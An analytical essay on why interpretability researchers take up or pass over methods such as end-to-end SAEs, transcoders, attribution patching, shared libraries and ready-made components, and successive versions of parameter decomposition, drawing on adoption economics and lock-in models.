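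The small size of the benefit may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of switching. When Braun and colleagues tested their SAEs on whether a model could still match verbs to their subjects, they found no obvious advantage for the end-to-end versions. Karvonen tested his on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful SAEs are for interpretability tasks, and got mixed results. One common type of SAE became better at isolating single concepts but worse on a test of whether removing dictionary items could stop a classifier from relying on a misleading association. If a lower prediction loss doesn't make an SAE better at its user's task, the benefit *g* is close to zero and even a small switching cost outweighs it.

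End-to-end SAEs also lost their most natural advocates. According to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the group led by Lee Sharkey, one of the method's creators, gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began decomposing networks' weights instead. This would have reduced the use of end-to-end SAEs however easy they were to adopt.

### Transcoders

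Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. MLPs make circuits very hard to trace with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through a very large number of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection varies from input to input.

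*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate the limits of patching experiments. Suppose patching on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many sentences gives a general picture but loses the explanation of any one of them.

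Their solution was to replace the MLP with a transcoder that imitates it. The direct contribution of an earlier item *i* to a later item *j* then becomes

*z*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is how strongly item *i* is active on the current input, *d*ᵢ is the direction that item *i* adds to the network's running sum of activations, and *e*ⱼ is the direction to which item *j* responds. The bracketed part depends only on weights, so it is the same for every input. A researcher can calculate it without running the model on any text and learn which items are able to influence which others. The same approach can link an item directly to the model's vocabulary. For one item in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring word pieces included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the item responds to Polish and similar surnames.

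Transcoders also scored well on the usual tests. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder items and 38 of 50 SAE items from the same layer, a difference too small to mean much. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as good as SAEs at preserving the model's predictions with few active items. This comparison may have slightly favoured transcoders, because the team tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both. In early 2025, other researchers tested the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output, on models of up to 2 billion parameters. It had lower reconstruction error than SAEs at the same level of interpretability, and the researchers urged the field to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs.

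It is less clear that these scores led to wider use. Google's first Gemma Scope collection, in 2024, consisted mostly of SAEs and included a single set of transcoders. Google DeepMind (2025) released the second collection that December, with transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes. Between the two releases, Anthropic published its circuit-tracing research, which used cross-layer transcoders to follow computations through several steps in one of its commercial models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and several later ones.

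McDougall and colleagues cite Anthropic's work as a reason to model interactions between layers, and present their collection as a response to a surge of research on circuits. In its announcement, Google DeepMind similarly says it included transcoders because the skip and cross-layer versions make multi-step computations easier to decipher. So in Google's case, the new kind of analysis seems to have mattered more than the scores.

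This is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The skip-transcoder comparison and Anthropic's research appeared within a few months of each other, so we can't separate their effects by timing alone. Google's published collection shows what it expected people to want, but not how many people used it. The main groups involved are also not fully independent of the method's creators. Nanda is an author of both the 2024 transcoder paper and *Gemma Scope 2*. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues had proposed the idea before Dunefsky's team developed it, so Anthropic's later use is not a clear case of adopting someone else's method.

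Even so, the case fits the inequality. A slightly better score would be of little benefit to an SAE user, but transcoders also let researchers trace a connection through an MLP on all inputs at once, which SAEs do not. This may be very useful for tracing circuits and of no use for detecting harmful requests, which would explain why Google supplied both SAEs and transcoders. Anthropic's results may also have raised other researchers' estimates of *p* by showing that this kind of analysis could work on a large model.

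The amount of computation required still affected which transcoders Google built. In a straightforward implementation, the computation for a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer connect to the outputs of later ones. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

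### Attribution patching

Attribution patching takes much less effort to adopt. It is a fast approximation to activation patching, which many interpretability researchers already used. Activation patching requires a separate model run for each activation tested. This is manageable for a few dozen tests on a small model, but not for testing every neuron at every position in the text.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes how to estimate all of these effects together. The researcher takes a pair of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activations. A backward pass, the calculation that networks normally use in training, then shows how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each activation. The estimated effect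 of patching an activation is

(*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) · (∂*m*/∂*a*)

where the first bracket is the difference between the activation's values in the two runs, *m* is the measure of the answer (here, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John"), and ∂*m*/∂*a* is its sensitivity to the activation, taken on the corrupted prompt. This amounts to assuming that the answer changes along a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other.

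Attribution patching replaces thousands of runs with two forward runs and one backward run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), so testing every head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four of those runs, so Nanda estimates a speed-up of 30,000 times. He admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would test whole groups of activations first and look closely only at the important ones.

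The approximation is good for small parts of the network, such as the output of a single attention head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a given position. Replacing that much at once moves the model far from the point where the straight line is accurate. Nanda recommends using the method to find promising activations, which the researcher can then check with ordinary patching. That check catches activations that only seemed important but misses any that the approximation wrongly dismissed, which Nanda regards as the more serious error.

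For someone who already does activation patching, almost every part of switching takes little effort. There are no new components to train. The prompts and the measure of the answer stay the same, so the new results are on the same scale as the old ones, and the method can be explained to readers in one sentence. Once the three runs are complete, the calculation takes about a line of code, and Nanda supplied a worked example in a library he had written. The researcher can also keep using the old method, which limits the damage if the approximation fails. With *p* and *g* as in the earlier example, a researcher who spent 3 hours switching would recover that time by the third use.

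By 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues were listing attribution patching among the standard ways to measure how much one part of a network contributes to another. Nanda, the method's author, also co-wrote that paper, so better evidence comes from a group that does not include him. Braun and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues used a similar approximation in 2024 to build circuits out of SAE items. These mentions show that the method spread beyond its author, but not how widely. Nanda's prominence could also explain why researchers took it up.

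### Do researchers decide this way?

Hardly any researchers estimate *p*, *g* and *n* before choosing a method, and most could not. They learn how often a method works, and how much time it saves, mainly by using it, and by then they have already spent much of the time that switching takes. They also choose methods for reasons that have little to do with saving time. A student may use what the supervisor uses, and a group may take up a technique because a prestigious laboratory has just published a paper using it.

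But people can respond to *C* without calculating it. A student who abandons a method after a week of failed training runs has reacted to *C*, whatever their reason for trying it. Projects that take too long are also less likely to become papers, so even if everyone chose methods at random, quicker methods would appear more often in the literature. Copying a respected colleague can also be sensible, because the colleague's success is some evidence about *p*.

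I find this objection less troubling than another one, that the inequality is too flexible.

Nobody has measured its four quantities for any interpretability method, so a writer can explain any outcome afterwards by adjusting whichever is convenient. For example, either a high *C*, as Karvonen supposes, or a low *g* would explain the low uptake of end-to-end SAEs equally well.

The inequality is more informative about the effects of changes in cost. If the cost of a method falls sharply and its use does not rise much, cost was probably not the main obstacle. End-to-end training comes close to such a test, since its cost fell sharply in 2025 and the later examples of its use are mostly baselines and side experiments. The inequality also predicts that when costs fall, most new adopters should be people who would use the method more than occasionally but not constantly. Constant users would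 have switched at the old cost, and occasional users still won't switch at the new one. Checking this would require records of how often individual researchers use a method, which nobody has collected.

It also explains how a method's authors and everyone else can disagree about its value without either being mistaken. The authors have already learned the method, trained its components and run the comparisons, so using it again takes them almost no extra work. They also developed it on problems where it works, so their *p* is close to 1. In the worked example, they would save 2 hours with every use, while a newcomer would expect to lose 14 hours overall by taking it up.

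## Software, ready-made components and lock-in

A method takes less work for a newcomer to use when someone else has already written the code and trained the components. The most direct evidence that this affects people's choices comes from a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked people to describe a recent project involving an explanation method and say why they chose that method.

### Why practitioners chose their methods

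Forty-three people answered the survey. Nine had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34, most of them academics. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a method. Eighteen (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or had good documentation, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) said it had rigorous research behind it.

The question asked only why respondents had chosen a specific method within a class they had already settled on. These figures therefore help explain why someone picked one feature-attribution technique over another, but not why they wanted feature attribution (scoring each part of an input by its contribution to the output) in the first place. Ease of implementation and good documentation were also combined in one answer option, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

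The 34 people weren't a random sample, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that those who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share citing ease or documentation could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 69%, and the share citing rigorous research from 17% to 46%. Among the nine people left out of the main results, six cited rigorous research and five cited ease, the reverse of the order among the 34.

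Only 4 of the 34 said they could not find an easy off-the-shelf implementation, while 10 had trouble with computing resources or data and 13 with fitting the method into their existing work. The first figure may understate how often missing software is an obstacle, because all 34 had used some method, and anyone who gave up for lack of code would have had no project to describe.

The respondents probably also differ from the people who develop and study interpretability methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. Many attribution techniques need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas activation patching needs access to its internals. Half the respondents were producing explanations for experts in other fields, who may care more about a clear chart than about the technique behind it. Interpretability researchers write code as part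 of their job and may be more willing to build their own tools, but those tools are harder to build, so a ready-made one saves them more work. Four users of mechanistic interpretability are too few to show which effect is larger.

### What a library does for a method

A network normally discards most of its activations once later layers have used them, so a researcher has to interrupt the computation at the right place to read or change one. PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, allows this through hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen component runs.

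Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compare hooks with their own library, NNsight, on a small experiment. They raise three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value, which reverses the meaning of the model's output from "truth" to "lie". With hooks, it takes six lines of code to write the function, attach it, prepare the prompt, run the model and detach the function. With NNsight it takes three, because the library already exposes the input and output of every component.

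Saving three lines of code is trivial, but the benefit grows when an experiment touches hundreds of places in the network, because each place would need its own hook. A hook that someone forgets to remove can also alter the next run without warning.

NNsight can also run experiments remotely. It records the researcher's instructions without executing them, and the researcher can send them to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded for many users, by changing one setting. Few academic groups have the graphics processors to run a model with 530 billion parameters themselves, which takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

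Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that such engineering barriers had kept researchers on weak models. They examined 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research and recorded the largest open model each studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models existed by then. Engineering barriers are a plausible reason, but small models are also easier to study exhaustively, and a researcher with a basic question about how networks work may not need a more capable model.

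TransformerLens, which Nanda created, originally contained a single implementation of the transformer, and its developers translated each supported model into that form. A researcher could then write an experiment for one model and run it on another by changing the model's name. The shared code was difficult to read, according to TransformerLens' own *Getting Started* guide.

Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes adding new models as the biggest problem in earlier versions of the library. Every new architecture took significant work to translate, and any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. The library fell behind in supporting new models, while requests for specific ones piled up.

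Version 3.0, released in April 2026, leaves each model's original code in place and wraps it in an adapter that gives its components standard names. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture. The library now supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from about 200 models in version 2. Many of these are variants of the same designs, and the developers may not have verified each one.

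Upgrading also takes work. The old TransformerLens loader rearranged a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse, without changing the model's predictions. The new one leaves the weights alone unless the user asks otherwise, so a researcher who moves an experiment across without noticing the change may get different internal values from the same model. TransformerLens provides side-by-side recipes for converting old code, and a compatibility layer keeps most of that code running until it is converted. At release, the new loader lacked the old one's options for spreading a model across several processors.

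Maintaining the library also takes money. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to ask for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a mentee. He estimated that $30,000 in total would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. One commenter counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta and from several AI safety organisations. Meyer later stepped back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him elsewhere, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026.

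Hundreds of projects therefore depended on a tool that one person at a time was mostly responsible for. A new method is even more vulnerable if its only code sits in its author's repository. If the author moves to another subject, the code may not work on next year's models, and anyone who wants the method will have to repair the code before finding out whether the method is any good.

SAELens is a similar tool for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers can use it to train SAEs, analyse them, and download ones that others have trained, according to *SAE Lens*, its page on PyPI (the public index of Python packages).

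These libraries help outsiders less. Orgad and colleagues cite TransformerLens and NNsight as examples of the specialised software that discourages outsiders from using interpretability methods.

### What ready-made components add

A software library saves researchers much of the programming but not the training, which can be the larger expense. McDougall and colleagues note that training a comprehensive set of SAEs remains costly compared with training probes or finding steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Published SAEs spare other researchers most of this expense, at least for the models the SAEs were trained on.

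The largest such release is probably Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes components for ten models, covering five sizes of Gemma 3 in both basic and chat-trained versions. Every layer has SAEs at three places and two kinds of transcoder, each in two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, for a total of twelve SAEs and eight transcoders. Four selected layers in each model have more. Google DeepMind says that making the collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total.

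No single user would have needed to spend that much. Someone studying one behaviour in one model may want only one SAE, and the fair comparison is with training that one. But few people know at the start which layer, dictionary size or sparsity they will need, and with a full collection they can try several in an afternoon. Google DeepMind also saves newcomers some of the trial and error its team has already gone through by recommending where to begin. It suggests SAEs with about 262,000 dictionary items and 30 to 60 active at a time for finding items connected to a behaviour. For tracing circuits it suggests transcoders, possibly with smaller dictionaries because circuit tracing can require a great deal of computation.

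Components and libraries also make each other more useful. Google's download page, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, shows how to load the SAEs through SAELens in a few lines of code. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, visitors can search for dictionary items, test them on their own text and steer a model with them, all without having to load the SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* advertises free tools that need no setup or graphics processor, and lists 8.6 million neurons from ten models alongside the SAEs and transcoders. Researchers who train their own components can run a private copy of the site, as Neuronpedia's blog *The Residual Stream* explains, which gives them the same search pages and charts without having to build them.

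Anthropic opened its circuit-tracing method to outsiders in 2025 by releasing a code library for open models and an interactive page on Neuronpedia. Readers could trace a prompt in a browser before deciding whether to install anything. This is a clear example of what Rogers calls trialability, and few academic authors could offer it on their own.

Everyone who uses a shared component inherits its faults. Researchers found flaws in the SAEs of the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, and Google changed the training technique for the second collection to fix some of them. Studies that used the earlier SAEs may have inherited those flaws even if they were otherwise done correctly. A large collection for one family of models also gives people a reason to study that family, whether or not it suits their question.

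### What the download figures show

DepScope, a site that monitors software packages, lists 19,775 weekly downloads of TransformerLens in April 2026 on its *transformer_lens* page. Its *sae-lens* page lists 18,241 weekly downloads of SAELens. The two figures count many of the same installations, because SAELens depends on TransformerLens and a fresh installation of SAELens normally downloads both. If every SAELens download also included TransformerLens, and both figures covered the same week, only about 1,500 TransformerLens downloads would have come from people who didn't want SAELens. The real number could be much higher, because a computer that already has TransformerLens need not download it again.

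Use of SAELens has almost certainly grown. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page recorded 2,577 downloads in a month, or roughly 600 a week, when the package was about two months old. The later figure is about thirty times higher. An unknown part of the rise comes from automated systems, some of which download every new version, and SAELens has published 239 versions. The figures also don't distinguish a researcher who trains SAEs every week from a student who loads one for a class exercise.

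### How an early lead can outlast a better rival

Sixteen of the 34 survey respondents chose a method partly because it was popular. This can be sensible, because a popular method has more tutorials, fewer undiscovered bugs and more colleagues who can help. Each new user therefore makes the method slightly more attractive to the next, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption.

W. Brian Arthur showed how this can lead to lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between two technologies one at a time, in random order, and some naturally prefer one while others prefer the other. In a small version with invented numbers, methods A and B are both new, half of all researchers trace circuits, and half build monitors for harmful behaviour. Each earlier user of a method adds one point to its value.

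| Researcher | Value of method A | Value of method B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces circuits | 10 + earlier users of A | 8 + earlier users of B |
| Builds monitors | 4 + earlier users of A | 10 + earlier users of B |

At first, everyone picks the method that suits their work, so the lead shifts at random. Suppose several circuit researchers happen to arrive early, and A has nine users when B has two. The next person builds monitors and would get 4 + 9 = 13 points from A but only 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so they pick A, as does everyone after them. Once A is seven users ahead, B never gains another user. B needs a lead of only three to attract the circuit researchers as well, after which A gains no more users.

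B is the better method for the field as a whole. With equal numbers of earlier users, it is worth two points more than A to the average researcher. B is therefore more likely to win, but A has a 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, chance of reaching its decisive lead first. On average, one of the two methods reaches its decisive lead after 21 people have chosen. If A came out earlier and already had seven users when B was published, B would never gain any users.

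Everyone in this example chooses sensibly, even though each new choice of A makes the problem worse. A monitor builder who arrives when A has seven users and B has none would get 11 points from A or 10 from B. If those seven had chosen B, B would give the newcomer 17. But a newcomer can't move seven other people, so they choose A. The same reasoning applies to the adoption inequality, where other people's use of a method raises its expected benefit and makes it easier to switch to.

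Economists disagree about how often lock-in happens. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived only because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better rival layout was poor. To show lock-in, someone has to show that a better alternative was available and that people stayed away from it because others used the old method, as well as that the old method has many users.

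### Why the lead may not last in interpretability

Arthur's example assumes that each earlier user's contribution is permanent, but in interpretability much of it doesn't last. SAEs trained on older models lose most of their value when researchers move to newer ones. Suppose A has seven users when a new generation of models makes half the support for it useless. A is then worth only 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 points to a monitor builder, who will choose B because it is worth 10.

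Researchers can also use two methods at once, which Arthur's model does not allow. Google supplied both SAEs and transcoders, and TransformerLens users can run both activation patching and attribution patching. The gains from extra users probably level off as well. For example, a tenth good tutorial helps far fewer people than the first. Arthur recognised that two technologies can end up sharing a market when such gains run out.

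The field does show signs of moving on. Google gave transcoders a much larger place in its second Gemma Scope collection than in its first. ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, planned to replace the first collection with the second in its teaching material. TransformerLens itself changed how it loads models after years of gaining users.

But these changes mostly kept researchers within the same family of tools. A student who moves from one Gemma Scope to the next is still using SAEs. TransformerLens kept its old commands because so much existing code relied on them, though Larson says the extra names take real work to maintain. Google DeepMind, one of the main suppliers of SAEs, published Gemma Scope 2 after giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, in the hope that the community would still find them useful. The team may simply have been meeting existing demand,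 but researchers who want to use SAEs now have better ready-made components than any rival method can offer.

Researchers therefore seem more likely to get locked into software and habits than into any particular version of a method. A new technique that works on activations can use the access points in TransformerLens, and a new kind of SAE can use much of SAELens. Neither library helps as much with a method that splits up a network's weights, so that method has to be enough better to justify the work of building new tools. This is an inference, because nobody has compared methods that differ only in how well they fit the existing software.

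### LIME and SHAP

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are feature-attribution methods whose creators released them as Python packages. Both can explain a single prediction without access to the model's internals, so the same package works on a credit-scoring formula or a large neural network.

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near the original input. The weights serve as the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a score of 80. The score would be 50 with no information about the applicant, 60 with only the income, and 55 with only the debts. Income adds 10 points when it is included first and 25 when it is included after debts, so SHAP credits it with the average, 17.5. Debts get 12.5 by the same rule, and the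 two credits add up to the 30-point difference between 50 and 80.

Both methods have well-known faults. LIME's user has to decide which altered inputs count as near the original, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that it is unclear what this setting is supposed to control. SHAP has to fill in missing information, and can produce combinations that no real applicant would have. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a model that discriminated on real records but not on artificial ones. LIME's explanations largely missed the discrimination, and SHAP's partly missed it.

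Users may be unaware of such problems. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites research by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted their results too much. Hong and colleagues also interviewed 22 practitioners, much of whose interpretability work consisted of persuading other people in their organisation. One data scientist in finance described giving internal auditors and compliance staff plots that they could pass on to their superiors. This suggests one reason why popularity matters to these users, since a chart from a familiar package is easier to defend to colleagues than a better one that nobody recognises.

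Packaging may not be the only reason these methods succeeded. They also met a common need, and their ability to work with any model would have attracted users even if the software had been clumsy. Users of feature attribution also didn't all settle on one tool. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 techniques, so the most popular technique had at most nine. The respondents often chose what was popular but still used many different methods, which is some evidence against strong lock-in, though the group was very small.

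LIME and SHAP show that published criticism is not enough to stop people using a convenient method. Feature attribution was the subject of 18% of papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' literature count, but 71% of the survey respondents had used it. The two figures describe different populations, so they are only weak evidence that these methods are more prominent in practice than in research.

### Packages of theory and technique

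The sociologist Joan Fujimura described a broader kind of package in work published from the late 1980s. She asked why so many cancer laboratories had turned to oncogenes, genes that can help cause cancer when altered, and concluded that researchers had taken up a theory and a set of techniques together. She called this combination a standardized package.

The theory that cancer begins with changes to normal genes was general enough for people who studied viruses, inheritance or cell growth to connect it to their existing problems. Recombinant DNA methods let researchers cut, copy and transfer genes, and by the early 1980s laboratories could learn these methods from manuals, buy the supplies and get genetic material from colleagues. A laboratory could therefore put together what Fujimura called a "doable" problem, one it could expect to solve with the people, money and skills it had.

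Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) resemble such a package. The theory is that a network represents many concepts as combinations of a few directions in its activations. The technique is the SAE itself, and SAELens, Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia provide the supplies. A student with a few months can choose a behaviour, load an SAE, look for features that respond to the behaviour and test whether changing them affects it. Even a disappointing result fits a recognised type of paper. This could explain part of the rush to SAEs after 2023 better than software alone can, because a well-written library is little help to a student who can't see what project to use it for.

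The comparison also has a limit, because an SAE is more closely tied to its theory than recombinant DNA techniques were to the oncogene theory. Those techniques were useful for many purposes, so a biologist who abandoned the theory could keep the equipment. If a network doesn't represent concepts as sparse combinations of directions, it is hard to know what the items in an SAE's dictionary mean, even if they are easy to download. Fujimura's account explains how a package spreads among researchers without assuming that its theory is correct, so it cannot settle whether the theory behind SAEs is correct.

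### Whether coding agents change the cost

AI systems that write and run code might weaken all these advantages. If an agent could rebuild a method from its paper in an afternoon, the lack of a maintained library would matter much less. No study appears to have measured whether agents have made interpretability methods easier to reimplement.

By April 2026 Larson had begun developing a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters for TransformerLens, but he gave no figures for the time it might save. Adapters also suit an AI agent unusually well, because the library has tests that compare a wrapped model's outputs with those of the original, so a contributor can catch many of the agent's errors automatically. If an agent implements a method that has no public code, there is no original to compare with. The program may run and draw convincing charts but differ from the paper in an important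 detail, and checking for this takes expertise that a newcomer lacks.

Agents would also do little to reduce the computation needed to train components, and they may work best with popular libraries because those appear more often in their training data. A fair test would compare how long researchers take to reproduce a known result using the same unfamiliar method with and without an agent. Timing only how long they take to get the code running would leave out most of the work.

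## Methods seen as a first iteration, and the case for waiting

A researcher may accept that a method works and has good enough software, but still not use it because a better version seems to be on the way. Readers, and sometimes the method's own developers, see it as a first iteration.

### Rosenberg's argument

The economist Nathan Rosenberg made the general case for waiting in a 1976 article, reprinted as the book chapter *On technological expectations* (1983). He argued that economists studying how quickly firms adopt new technology had neglected what firms expect to happen next. A factory owner who expects a much better machine in two years may be sensible to turn down one that would pay for itself, because it will soon be obsolete. The same decision looks irrational to an observer who assumes that machines will stay as they are.

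Faster progress can slow adoption. If a field's tools improve every few months, people have more reason to put off learning any of them.

In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) tested a model of firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and found support for Rosenberg's argument. This is only indirect evidence about researchers, because a firm that buys a machine ties up money, while taking up a research method mostly takes time.

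### A choice over twelve months

Suppose a researcher's project will last 12 months. Version 1 of a method takes 50 hours to adopt and then saves 8 hours a month. Version 2 may appear at the end of month 4, and would take 30 hours to adopt and save 14 hours a month. If the researcher waits for version 2 and it doesn't appear by then, they adopt version 1 instead. The table gives the hours saved over the year, minus the hours spent on adoption.

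| | Version 2 appears | Version 2 never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt version 1 now | (4 × 8 − 50) + (8 × 14 − 30) = 64 | 12 × 8 − 50 = 46 |
| Wait until month 4 | 8 × 14 − 30 = 82 | 8 × 8 − 50 = 14 |

Waiting saves the researcher 18 hours more than adopting now if version 2 is certain to appear, and 32 hours less if it never appears. If version 2 has probability *q* of appearing on time, the researcher expects to save 46 + 18*q* hours by adopting now and 14 + 68*q* hours by waiting. Waiting is therefore better only if version 2 has more than a 64% chance of appearing on time.

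A quicker way to get this number is to compare the hours lost by waiting with the hours saved. Waiting always loses four months of savings from version 1, or 32 hours. It saves the 50 hours the researcher would have spent on version 1, but only if version 2 appears. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that version 2 appears is above 32/50, or 64%. The size of version 2's improvement doesn't affect this threshold, provided that version 2 is good enough for users of version 1 to switch. So the chance that version 2 arrives, and the date, matter more to the decision than how impressive it sounds.

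Even a small delay in version 2 can weaken or reverse the case for waiting. If version 2 would appear at month 6, waiting is better only if the chance that it appears exceeds about 96%. If it would appear at month 7, waiting is worse even when version 2 is certain. Making version 1 easier to adopt also weakens the case for waiting. If ready-made components cut the time needed to adopt it from 50 hours to 30, the researcher should adopt it immediately, because waiting would avoid 30 hours of work but lose the 32 hours that version 1 would save in the meantime.

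The decision also depends heavily on how much time experience with version 1 saves in adopting version 2. If it halves the 30 hours that version 2 takes to adopt, the threshold rises to 91%. If it saves 20 hours, adopting now is better even when version 2 is certain. But experience doesn't always carry over. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic research, cites a model by Chari and Hopenhayn in which each technology requires its own skills.

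The same reasoning doesn't justify waiting forever. Suppose version 2 has arrived at month 4 and version 3 is due at month 8. Waiting again would give up 56 hours of savings to avoid 30 hours of work, so the researcher should adopt version 2.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition illustrates this argument well because one team published three versions of it in 16 months. It splits up a network's weights, the numbers set during training, whereas SAEs and transcoders work with the activations those weights produce.

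Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid several problems with SAEs. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a broad feature into several narrower ones, so the features a researcher finds depend on the dictionary size they chose. Parameter components have to add up to the network's weights, which makes it harder for the method to produce spurious extra components.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) that January. APD treats all the weights it decomposes as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

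θ ≈ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_*C*

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would hold everything the network uses to store that fact. Removing that component would then change the output only for inputs where the network needs the fact.

APD trains the components towards three goals. Their sum should match the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning it spans few layers and few independent directions within each layer. To pursue the second goal, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, much as attribution patching does. It then keeps only the components with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the output on their own.

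The team tested APD on toy networks for which it believed it knew the correct decomposition. One network had learned to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own. APD split about 100,000 of the network's weights into components for the individual functions, although some components also included part of a second function.

Braun and colleagues wrote that APD was suitable only for toy models. Each component takes up as much memory as the original network, so a thousand components for a network with 28 million weights would require storing 28 billion numbers. APD also needed extensive tuning, particularly of the number of components to keep active, which nobody would normally know in advance for a real model. Its gradient estimates could also be unreliable. The team called APD an "initial version" and listed fixing these faults as the next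 step.

That list gave readers a good reason to wait. One early reader thought APD was the most exciting interpretability research since SAEs. An author agreed, assuming the method could become more robust and work on larger models. Readers could therefore admire, discuss and cite APD without yet having a reason to run it.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), who had all helped create APD, called it "impractical" in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They introduced a successor, SPD, which addressed the amount of compute APD needed, its sensitivity to settings and its reliance on gradient estimates.

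To use less memory, SPD splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called subcomponents, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 50 columns, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers to store, while a full copy of the matrix takes 50,000. The researcher can later group subcomponents that work together.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with small networks that learn to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A subcomponent with a predicted importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, while one with an importance of 0 can disappear. If this changes the output, some of the predictions were too low. A separate penalty pushes the predictions down so that they don't all end up high. The user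 no longer has to choose how many components are active.

SPD was more accurate than APD on the toy networks. In two versions of the simplest one, APD's components had the right directions but were about 7% and 11% too small, while SPD's were within about 1% of the correct size. SPD also succeeded on a three-layer network that had been too difficult for APD.

SPD contradicted one APD result. APD had split the output weights of the 50-neuron network into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function, but SPD found a single block that the network used for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the APD result was wrong, probably because the team had chosen a poor value for the number of active components. An outsider who had built on that result in the spring would have had to redo the work in the summer. The twelve-month example counts only hours spent and saved, so it leaves out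 this risk of adopting early.

SPD still had results only on toy models, the largest with about 102,000 weights. The SPD paper predicted that larger models would require more stable training. The method also needed a way to group subcomponents when the right answer was unknown, and some results depended on the random starting point.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) presented the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It keeps most of SPD but tests the decomposition more severely. SPD weakens or removes supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, which rarely hits on the most damaging combination, so a decomposition can pass even if it wrongly labels some subcomponents unimportant. VPD also searches for the combination that changes the output most, then trains the decomposition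 to withstand it. It adds an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents and a further penalty to keep them simple.

The team applied VPD to a small four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD decomposed about 28 million of them, roughly 270 times as many as in SPD's largest test. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text.

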